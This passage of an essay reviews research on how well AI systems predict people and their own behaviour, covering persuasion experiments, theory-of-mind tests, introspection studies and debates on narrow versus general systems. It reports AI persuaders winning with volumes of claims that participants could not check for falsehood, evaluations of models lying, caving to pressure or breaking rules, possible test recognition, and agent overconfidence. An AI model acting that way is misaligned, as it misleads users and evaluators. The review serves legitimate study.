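Other critics suspected that Centaur merely continues patterns in people's past choices without using the details of the experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026) tested this in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, using smaller models that they had trained on the same data. Removing the instructions from 27 experiments reduced the models' advantage over guessing by only 16 percent. When the researchers also replaced what participants saw and were told with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than guessing, so they clearly use that content. The result doesn't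 show how much a model could predict from past choices alone if it were trained to do so, since the vague prompts were unlike anything in the training data.

Orr and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. That counts against it as a theory of the mind, but a model of people's reactions doesn't have to explain how they think. It matters more whether Centaur's predictions hold up outside the experiments it learned from. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (LAPITHS, 2026) argues that nobody can interpret such a model's scores without examining its training data.

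Oh and Gobet's results support that caution. Eight of their models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, assigned a probability of 58 to 60 percent to people's actual choices in familiar experiments, but only 36 to 45 percent in eighteen new ones. A general model with 14 billion parameters and no training on psychology data reached 42 percent on the new experiments, and only three of their fourteen fine-tuned models beat it.

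### What groups of people answer

A bank's depositors are a group, and the agency needs to know how many of them will withdraw their money, not which ones. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 language models on this kind of prediction. They combined 20 datasets of surveys and experiments, with participants from more than 130 countries, and asked each model what share of a group had chosen each answer. The score for a question is

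S = 100 × (1 − distance of the prediction from the real shares / distance of equal shares from the real shares)

If 80 percent of people say yes and 20 percent say no, a model that predicts 62 and 38 percent scores 40, and one that predicts an even split scores 0. (The benchmark averages the second distance over each dataset, so that near-even questions don't distort the result.)

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most models scored below 20. Ten scored below zero, which means their predictions were less accurate than assuming that all answers were equally popular. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, and newer models may do better.

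The models were best at predicting stated opinions. They were worse at predicting choices, such as which of two gambles people would take. On conspiracy beliefs, manipulative attitudes and what people find funny, even the best models often did worse than guessing an even split between the answers. Predictions also got worse when the models were asked about a narrower group, by about 1 point when the group was described by gender and by 10 when it was described by how religious it was. The researchers had selected questions on which groups disagree strongly, so the drop is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

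The agency would be asking about a choice, and predictions are weaker for choices. It would also be asking how that choice changes with the published number, but SimBench covers only answers to single, self-contained questions.

### What other people believe

A depositor's decision depends partly on what she thinks other depositors know. Psychologists test this kind of reasoning with false-belief tasks. In one, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. A child who understands beliefs will say the person expects chocolate.

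*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new false-belief tasks, which models could not have memorised, and that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to such tasks. In one version, the bag of popcorn is transparent, so the person can see what is inside and has no false belief, but GPT-3.5 often missed the difference. Its success on the original task was therefore weak evidence that it could track what a person knows.

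Newer models that reason in writing before answering handle altered theory of mind tasks much better. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), they failed completely on only two kinds of alteration. In one failure, a Claude model classified the story as a "classic false belief task" and concluded that a character would not know that someone had moved a flower. The paper argues that a reader has to picture the scene to see why this is wrong.

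*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 open models by Trott and colleagues, in which larger models were more sensitive to what a character could be expected to know. It also notes that researchers disagree about whether language models have a "theory of mind", the ability to keep track of other people's mental states. For predicting depositors, whether a model's ability is called theory of mind matters less than the errors it makes. A model that fails after a small change in a test story will also mispredict some real people.

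### Persuasion

A persuader wants a particular reaction, so a very persuasive system may also be very good at predicting people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the first three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were writing to a person or a machine. The table gives the change in agreement relative to people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

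| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | Lead of the AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and could look up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

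In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

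The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

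This suggests that a system can be more persuasive than experts without understanding each listener better than the experts do. It doesn't prove that more claims cause more persuasion, because the limits changed length, speed and content together.

### Does it help to know the listener?

A more direct test is to give the system information about the person. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that did this with 76,977 people and 19 language models. Some models received the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. For others, the researchers used these details, plus nine facts such as age and party, to train the model or to select its replies. Tailoring changed opinions by an additional 0.43 points on average and never by more than one, while a typical conversation changed them by more than nine.

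Persuasion methods that depend on understanding the listener generally did poorly. Telling a model to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out their own experiences, was less effective than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best.

Other results on tailoring are mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which messages that GPT-4 tailored to as many as nine personal attributes worked no better than a good general message. It also describes a debate experiment in which basic personal information made an AI more persuasive but didn't help human debaters. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), tailored appeals for donations beat general ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than general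 ones, so tailoring based on a poor model of the listener can be less persuasive than not tailoring at all. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (September 2026) still calls the evidence mixed.

The evidence therefore suggests that a persuader can have a strong average effect through text without a detailed profile of each person. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was also statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups, so roughly the same approach worked in nearly all of them.

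A system that can influence someone without a profile of them may still rely on a model of people. It reads the person's replies and can respond to their objections. Conversations with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 percent more than a fixed 200-word message did, though part of the difference may come from the extra information in the conversations. A language model has also learned from its training text what people in general find convincing, which is a partial model of people even if it includes nothing about the listener.

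An average also hides the reactions that matter most in the earlier examples. A persuader can move a thousand people by an average of ten points without knowing which of them will react badly to the message. The patient who gives up treatment after reading his forecast would barely change that average.

### What the skill costs

Much of the ability comes from general language training, since Llama came close to the specialised psychological models before any additional training. That additional training takes little computing time. Binz and colleagues needed about five days on a single graphics processor, and Oh and Gobet needed between 3 and 49 hours per model. These figures exclude the original training of the language model and the collection of data from 60,000 people.

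On familiar experiments, a larger model adds very little. Fine-tuning improved Oh and Gobet's smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, from 48 to 59 percent, while a model 23 times as large reached only 60 percent after the same training. Each doubling of the data also helped less than the one before. On new experiments, larger models kept a clear advantage, with no sign of a limit. In SimBench, scores also rose with the logarithm of model size, so each equal gain required multiplying the size by the same factor. A system that faces the same few situations every day can therefore predict people with a small model, but a general assistant benefits from a large one.

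Larger models were also more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training computation. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and Tappin's team also trained a separate output-effect model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn, the system wrote at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for open models and made a small one, with 8 billion parameters, as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points for the leading commercial models. The system has to write at least twelve times as much text, but this is far less work than reasoning through every possible reaction.

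More thinking time did not help with predicting groups, as the SimBench scores show.

| Model | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.8 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.6 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| o4-mini | 27.8 | 29.0 |

Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning is too rational to match people's quick judgements. Such reasoning helps with false-belief tasks, but those have a correct answer. It may still help if a model learns to reason about people specifically. Oh and Gobet cite work in which training on risky choices produced chains of reasoning that improved predictions.

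Turning a language model into a helpful assistant can make it worse at predicting people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds this across model families and sizes. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compared assistants with the models they were made from on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining and other multi-round games. The original models were the better predictors almost ten times as often. In SimBench, assistants predicted better than the original models where most people agree, but worse where opinions vary widely. Training that rewards a single best answer seems to make a model underestimate how much people differ. A developer who wants both a good assistant and good predictions may have to keep two versions of the model.

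### Does skill at mathematics come with skill at predicting people?

Across eight models, Hu and colleagues found that SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, 0.86 with a test of graduate-level science questions, and 0.48 with competition mathematics. The weaker correlation with mathematics suggests that a system might become good at mathematics without also learning to predict people, if its designers didn't want it to.

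With only eight models, the difference between the correlations of 0.48 and 0.94 could be due to chance. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.48 in a sample of that size is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.9, and 0.94 with a true value from 0.7 to 0.99, so the ranges overlap. The comparison did not include a coding test.

The thinking-time results support the same conclusion as the correlations, since long reasoning is a standard way to improve at mathematics but did not improve predictions of groups. Oh and Gobet's smallest models also show that a system can predict familiar kinds of choices without much general ability.

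These results suggest that predicting people depends more on broad knowledge than on mathematical skill. They don't show that a general system must be able to predict people, because all these models learned from text by and about people. A model trained on such text gains some of that ability even if none of its tasks require it.

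## How well do current AI systems predict their own outputs?

A language model can learn how people behave from what they have written. But people wrote most of that text before the model existed, so the text describes, at most, how AI systems behave in general. To predict its own behaviour, a model needs a record of that behaviour or some way of using its own internal workings.

A model can predict its own output correctly without using any information that only it has. For example, if a hospital asks a model whether it would advise a patient with chest pain to see a doctor, the model can correctly answer yes, but so could anyone else, because nearly every AI assistant would give that advice. Researchers therefore compare the model with an equally informed outsider, such as a second model that has learned from a thousand of the first model's replies. If the first model predicts its own next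 reply better than the second does, it has "privileged access", meaning that it uses something about itself that the outsider can't see. If the two do equally well, the first may still have a useful self-model, but anyone with the replies could build the same one.

A model can also work out its answer internally and then report the property it was asked about, which lets it predict itself better than the outsider can. This kind of self-prediction takes at least as much computation as the answer itself, as with any program that simulates itself, and anyone able to run the model could do the same.

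### Models that learn to predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of the answer they would give to a prompt, such as the answer's second letter or whether it would be an even number. The models had to reply at once, without writing out any reasoning. At first, they were about as accurate as someone who always guesses the most common answer.

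The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on new kinds of prompts.

| Model whose answers are predicted | Correct predictions by the model itself | Correct predictions by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

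Each model predicted its own outputs better than the other model did, so the difference can't come from one of them being better at prediction in general. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's outputs levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model. They did not train it on any predictions about its new behaviour. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35 percent of the time and the old one 22 percent.

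Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. To predict the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might compute "Fuji" in its earlier layers and extract the "u" in later ones. This would explain why the models couldn't predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. A model can't generate a whole review within the computation that produces a single word. A hospital ordering envelopes for the letters a model will write next month would do better to check the length of last month's letters than to ask the model.

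The advantage also disappeared on a more practical question, whether Llama would give in when a user challenged its answer. Llama predicted this with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o, after training on Llama's behaviour, with 76.5 percent.

### Is the advantage only a matter of similarity?

Llama and GPT-4o differ in training data and design, and this alone may make Llama's behaviour easier for Llama to learn than for GPT-4o. If so, a model almost identical to Llama might predict that behaviour as well as Llama does. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers from which their training started.

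Song and colleagues checked which of two sentences each model considered more probable, then asked the model which was better English. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match those of a very similar model. The match improved with the similarity between two models, but there was no further improvement when the two were the same model. A second experiment, on which word should come next in a text, gave the same result. Even within one model, the correlation between answers and probabilities in the grammar test never exceeded 0.25.

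This does not refute the earlier result, because Song and colleagues didn't fine-tune their models to predict themselves and only suggest similarity as a possible explanation for what Binder and colleagues found. A direct test would repeat the 2024 experiment with nearly identical models.

Later comparisons gave conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model did as well on claims about the other's behaviour as the other did itself, although the two come from different families. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped others predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer. Those different models all came from other families, so similarity could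 again be the reason. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites evidence that models need less data to learn to explain themselves than to explain other models.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) claims that leading models have privileged access without special training. In one task, a model predicts the word at a given position among the first ten in its own response. In another, it reads an ethical dilemma and predicts, without reasoning in writing, which option it would choose after such reasoning. Across all the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty. But the other models had not learned from examples of the target model's behaviour, and a few thousand examples might remove the advantage.

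The dilemma task is more relevant to computing power, because a model that could predict its conclusion could skip the reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to the choices it made after reasoning than its immediate answers were. To find out why, the researchers examined a different model, Qwen3-32B. Asking it for a prediction spread its attention over more of the text, which they think leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, asking for a prediction may improve the prediction by making the model analyze the dilemma more carefully, even if it has no information about itself.

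### Reports on internal states

A self-model can also cover a system's current internal states, such as its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, had four models write a sentence and judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence on request and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no more accurate than chance, or than other models that read the same sentences.

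Song and colleagues require introspection to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They reject a weaker definition, which they compare to saying that a patient introspects when she reads her own thermometer. But a model's sampling temperature is an especially hard test case, because the software applies it after the network has calculated the probabilities of the possible next words. The network could detect the sampling temperature only from how improbable the chosen words were.

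In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) directly changed a Claude model's internal state. He recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while it processed a question about a word such as "dust". He then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represented dust. He told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked what it noticed. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection and identified the concept before the word had appeared in its output.

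With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported one, but some unreleased versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests often reported injections that hadn't happened. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

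In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, he put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally said the word was an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activations before the word appeared, it accepted the word as its own. The model therefore seems to check its earlier internal state to tell whether it intended an output, although not reliably.

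Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what such experiments measure. Two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some correct detections and very few false alarms. The researchers added trials that left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with something. Both models often classified these trials as injections too, and they still failed to separate the two kinds when the researchers offered "manipulated prompt" as an answer. The models may only be detecting that something is odd. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also argues that models detect an anomaly but can't identify its cause. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Claude, and their criticism applies to it less directly because its successes in Lindsey's experiment included naming the concept.

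Singh and colleagues also re-examined studies in which a model learns from examples to predict labels that researchers have calculated from its activations. In one study, the labels record how strongly the model favours a fact it has learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, over a false statement in the prompt. The researchers trained a simple classifier that saw only representations of the words for the two competing answers, or of the country and the false answer, before the network had processed them in context. For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier labelled 55 to 57 percent of cases correctly on one measure, compared with 48 percent for the model itself. The model could therefore have done the task from the wording alone. In a related task, when the researchers made the labels independent of what the sentences meant, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach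 by always guessing the most common label.

The evidence is better for knowledge that a model gained in training. Singh and colleagues describe work by Plunkett and others, who trained models to make choices using random weights for the options' features. The models then accurately reported those weights, which they couldn't have inferred from the question. They may have stored the weights as facts about themselves during training, without observing their decisions as they made them.

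### Predicting behaviour across many situations

To plan, a system would need to know how it tends to act. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models know this in *Strangers to Themselves*, using twelve models and nine evaluations of behaviour such as giving in to pressure, lying and breaking rules. For example, they measured how often a model abandons a correct answer under pushback in each of many school and university subjects, and asked the model to predict those rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern and 0 no relation.

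| Information available | Who predicts, and about whom | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's record in other situations | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
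| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, each about itself | 0.35 |

When both had the same record, the outside analyst predicted the model's behaviour better than the model itself did, and the difference was statistically significant. When the exact questions were shown, asking about AI agents in general predicted the model's behaviour as well as asking about the model. The models' answers also correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). Averaging other models' behaviour, without questioning any model, gave a correlation of 0.53.

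Part of this failure was unavoidable, because on some evaluations the models behave so similarly that there is little individual behaviour to predict. In two of the evaluations where they differ most, self-prediction given the exact questions scored only 0.11 and 0.22, but the model saw just the opening of a long interaction. The answers did add a little information to what the other models' behaviour already revealed. Asking in the second person mainly led models to predict lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and Blandfort and Pawar can't rule out that this explains why several leading models almost never misbehaved in the longer evaluations.

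The two researchers also fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour, as Binder and colleagues had done. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before the training. A forecaster has a similar problem when the audience reacts to the forecast, but here the system that learns the forecast is also the one that reacts to it.

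Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason models can predict their next word better than their habits. A model computes its next word in a single pass, and training can teach it to report a property of that word. But no single pass represents how often the model gives in to pressure across hundreds of conversations.

### What this means for the argument

Current systems are evidence against the argument that a general system must model its own outputs because they are part of the world, if that requires a detailed self-model. The twelve entries in Blandfort and Pawar's study included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which can do far more than the study's small models. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the more capable models' descriptions of themselves were only 0.02 more accurate than the small models', with a margin of error from −0.12 to 0.17. A small improvement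 is possible, but the more capable models evidently became so without learning to describe their own behaviour well.

These tests measure only what a model can put into words. A network could use predictions of its own next steps without being able to report them. MuZero, for example, uses estimates of what its own search will favour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that a model trained to interpret a network's activations usually does better if it starts as a copy of that network. A system may therefore contain useful information about itself that its answers don't express. The evidence shows that a system doesn't need a detailed self-model that it can put into words, but it may still need partial ones that it can't report.

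### Knowing what one can and cannot do

A system that works on long tasks may still need a rough model of itself. It should estimate its chance of success before starting a day-long task, and again halfway through to decide whether to continue or ask for help. Each estimate is only a single probability, however complicated the task is.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. All the models were overconfident. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family.

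They then offered the models nine contracts, each of which paid $1 for solving a task and cost $1 for failing. The models could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract earned nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would have earned 50 cents per contract. A system that correctly judged three quarters of the tasks it could solve and three quarters of those it couldn't would earn 25 cents. If a failure cost $10, the same system should decline every contract, because it would fail a quarter of the tasks it judged feasible. A coarse self-model must therefore be more accurate to be useful when failures are expensive.

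The models chose contracts roughly rationally given their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. Some Claude models and GPT-4.5 earned much more after seeing their earlier failures, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They became only slightly better at picking ones they could complete.

Barkan and colleagues gave models longer programming tasks, with up to 70 uses of tools such as running code, and asked them to re-estimate their chance of success after every step. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve. Only four of the ten models tested were significantly better at recognising success at the end than at the start, and models that reason before answering did no better than the others. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5,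 so current ones may differ. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found an even larger gap between estimated and actual success for a Gemini model, which put its success rate at 77 percent after finishing its tasks but had succeeded on only 22 percent. Asking a model to look for bugs in the work tended to give the most realistic estimates.

Training can correct much of an agent's error in predicting its own success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent that states its confidence at every step of a simulated task and receives a reward based on whether the whole attempt succeeds. Training reduced the average gap between its confidence and its success rate from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent also became better at choosing when to act, and its success at the tasks did not fall.

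An agent can evidently complete tasks without accurately estimating its own chances of success, so even this coarse self-model isn't necessary to do the work. It helps an agent decide which tasks to attempt, and it becomes more valuable as the consequences of failure become more serious, until it is no longer accurate enough to act on. That decision doesn't require privileged access. The trained agent recognised from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it had much more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. It had mostly learned which tasks are hard for it, and a separate program with a record of the agent's successes and failures could probably learn that too.

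## Could narrow systems win because they skip this modelling?

A car's engine controller adjusts the fuel mixture without predicting where the driver will go next or what its own later adjustments will be. It is a narrow optimiser, and the counterargument concludes that such systems may dominate general ones, which can mean three things:

- they get better results on a task from the same amount of computing;
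- they do a larger share of the work;
- they have more influence over what happens.

A system can lead in one of these ways and not in the others. The controller needs far less computation for its task than a general system would. It also makes many more decisions per journey than the driver, but the driver decides where the car goes. Most of the available evidence is about results on single tasks, and much less is about influence.

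### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Supporters of specialisation often cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. Wolpert proved that, averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems with any number of cases, every learner correctly predicts half of the cases it hasn't seen. For example, suppose a hospital knows whether two of three patients recovered and wants to predict the third result. If all eight possible patterns of recovery are equally likely, the two known results leave two patterns, and the third patient recovers in exactly one of them, so every prediction rule is right half the time.

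That average result applies to specialised learners too, so the theorem doesn't favour narrow systems. A learner beats chance only when its assumptions fit the problem. This helps narrow systems if each kind of problem needs its own assumptions, and general systems if the same assumptions fit many kinds.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems share a lot of structure. If all possible datasets were equally likely, nearly all data would have no pattern. Fewer than one in a million random strings of bits can be shortened by 21 bits or more, whereas real data usually compress well. Neural networks also favour simple patterns, including patterns in data they were not designed for. The researchers converted tables of data, such as airline delays, into images, and networks designed for computer vision learned from them.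 Even language models with random weights tended to generate simple number sequences.

The theorems therefore apply only in a world without structure, where nobody could learn from experience. *Social Algorithms* (2018) cites a later result by Wolpert and Macready that, even on average, some methods can be better than others when competitors evolve together. This is closer to the situation of a system whose users adapt to it.

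But Goldblum and colleagues' argument is about learning methods. A developer can use the same method to train one system for a thousand tasks or a separate system for each, and the shared structure of the world doesn't show which is better.

### Arguments for specialisation

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, add a practical argument to the theorems. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none, so a system that concentrates on a few will do better at them. But general intelligence requires many kinds of tasks, not infinitely many. For a finite number, the specialized system's advantage depends on whether learning one task helps with the others. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that it can, but point out that tasks can also compete for a network's capacity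 and reduce performance on each other, which researchers call negative transfer.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that human generality is an illusion. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but programs on ordinary computers easily beat him. They think people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

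Both sides can be right, because a tiny fraction of all possible problems may still include many kinds of useful ones. Goldfeder and colleagues want a system that can quickly learn any useful task, and they recommend world models as a way to achieve this. Such a system would be general in the sense used here, so their paper supports specialised components more than narrow optimisers.

The paper also draws on biology, where an organism that suits many environments is not ideal for any of them. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* disputes this kind of inference, arguing that the trade-offs that constrain evolved brains need not constrain AI.

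Beren Millidge, in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), compares two ways to build an agent. One keeps the world model, the planner and the goal separate, so the agent's owner can change the goal without touching the rest. The other trains a policy directly for a single goal. The trained policy takes much less computing because it doesn't have to plan every step from scratch, but it may be useless for any other goal. A flexible agent also has to learn facts that matter only for goals nobody has set yet. A hospital program whose only goal is normal blood pressure readings can ignore people's worry, but one that might be given other goals has to learn about it.

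Millidge concludes that specialisation takes relatively few resources and that full generality is "prohibitively expensive". But he doesn't predict that narrow systems will win, because people and current AI systems both fall between these extremes. The outcome depends on how much performance a system loses for each gain in generality, which he doesn't estimate. If the loss is small, a few general systems may take over most tasks. If it is large, there may be a great many small specialists.

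*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* considers whether general intelligence might be a collection of narrow optimisers. In this "ensemble" hypothesis, a general system selects or builds a narrow optimiser for each kind of problem and combines the results. The rival "compact" hypothesis is that a single efficient method works for most real problems, so a system that improves at prediction in one field also improves in others.

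Human vision provides some evidence for the ensemble hypothesis. Damage to one brain region can leave people unable to tell faces apart even though they still recognise objects, and a very rare condition impairs object recognition but spares faces. But in people born blind, the visual cortex takes over tasks such as reading braille, which suggests that a flexible learning method produces much of the specialisation. The essay describes itself as "exploratory and unconfident".

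If the ensemble hypothesis is right, a system would have to learn each field separately, which would make general systems slower to develop. Separate narrow systems wouldn't necessarily win, though, because something would still have to recognise each problem and choose the right optimiser for it, and a collection that includes such a chooser is a general system.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes getting general abilities from a large collection of AI services with bounded tasks. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep extending its range without any single agent that does everything. Drexler argues that such an agent would add little value.

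A system may still need a detailed model of people to do a bounded task well, though. Drexler gives the example of translation. The task is only to turn one text into another, but he expects that a translator would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering.

Many other programs need no such model. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky observed that most software acts without consulting anyone. Computers reallocate memory, cars change their fuel mixture and factory robots move their arms without first suggesting it to a person. People overlook this because they mostly notice the small part of software that communicates with them. Yudkowsky was arguing against Karnofsky's claim that software naturally takes the form of advice, but his examples also show that narrow systems already do a great deal of work. High-frequency trading programs, another of his examples,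 are a less simple case because other traders react to their orders.

### Arguments against

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems that choose their own actions will outcompete tools that only give advice. One reason is speed. If waiting for a person takes half the time of each decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of the process. Another is that a system can learn more from the same resources if it chooses which data to collect, which examples to study and how long to compute. AlphaGo, for example, reached professional level at Go by predicting human moves, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself.

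This argument supports agency, not breadth. AlphaGo could only play Go and an engine controller only runs an engine, yet both act without waiting for approval. If Gwern is right, advisory tools will lose to agents, but those agents may be just as narrow.

The argument for breadth is that many tasks can share one model. Suppose, using invented figures, that it takes 100 hours of computing to learn how patients respond to letters, and another 5 hours to adapt that knowledge to each task. Suppose also that a separate program for each task, learning only what that task requires, takes 25 hours. For two tasks, the separate programs take 50 hours and the shared model takes 110. The totals are equal at five tasks, and for ten the shared model takes 150 hours instead of 250.

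Current language models support the idea that broad training can be shared in this way. Without any training on the psychology experiments it was tested on, Llama predicted people's choices in them almost as well as specialised models did. But developers can also copy a broadly trained model and fine-tune each copy for one task, so specialists can benefit from shared training too. According to *DBES* (2026), applications frequently follow this "general-then-specialized" path. These specialists haven't skipped modelling people, however, because they start from a model that learned about people from text.

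Narrow systems can also fail when people adapt to them, as the hospital program does when calm patients learn to say they are worried. Counting the claims limits that damage, but in other cases more data only reinforce the system's mistake.

Navigation apps can make this kind of mistake. Suppose 2,000 drivers cross a town every morning by one of two routes. One route is a narrow road followed by a motorway, and the other is a motorway followed by a narrow road. Each motorway always takes 45 minutes, while each narrow road takes one minute for every 50 cars on it. Half the drivers choose each route, so every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

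An app then finds a back street that leads from the first narrow road to the second in two minutes. It is quicker for any single driver, so eventually all 2,000 take it. Both narrow roads now carry every car, and the journey takes 40 + 2 + 40 = 82 minutes. Returning to an old route would take a driver 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. These figures are invented too, but the effect is well known as Braess's paradox. The back street will still be the quickest way in new traffic data, so the app's advice is performatively stable, but everyone arrives 17 minutes later than before. Gwern notes that people regularly accuse Google Maps and Waze of making traffic worse, especially in Los Angeles.

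To avoid this, the app would need to model the effects of its own advice, but it would not need a detailed model of people. The assumption that most drivers take the quickest route they can see would be enough.

### How do specialists and general models compare?

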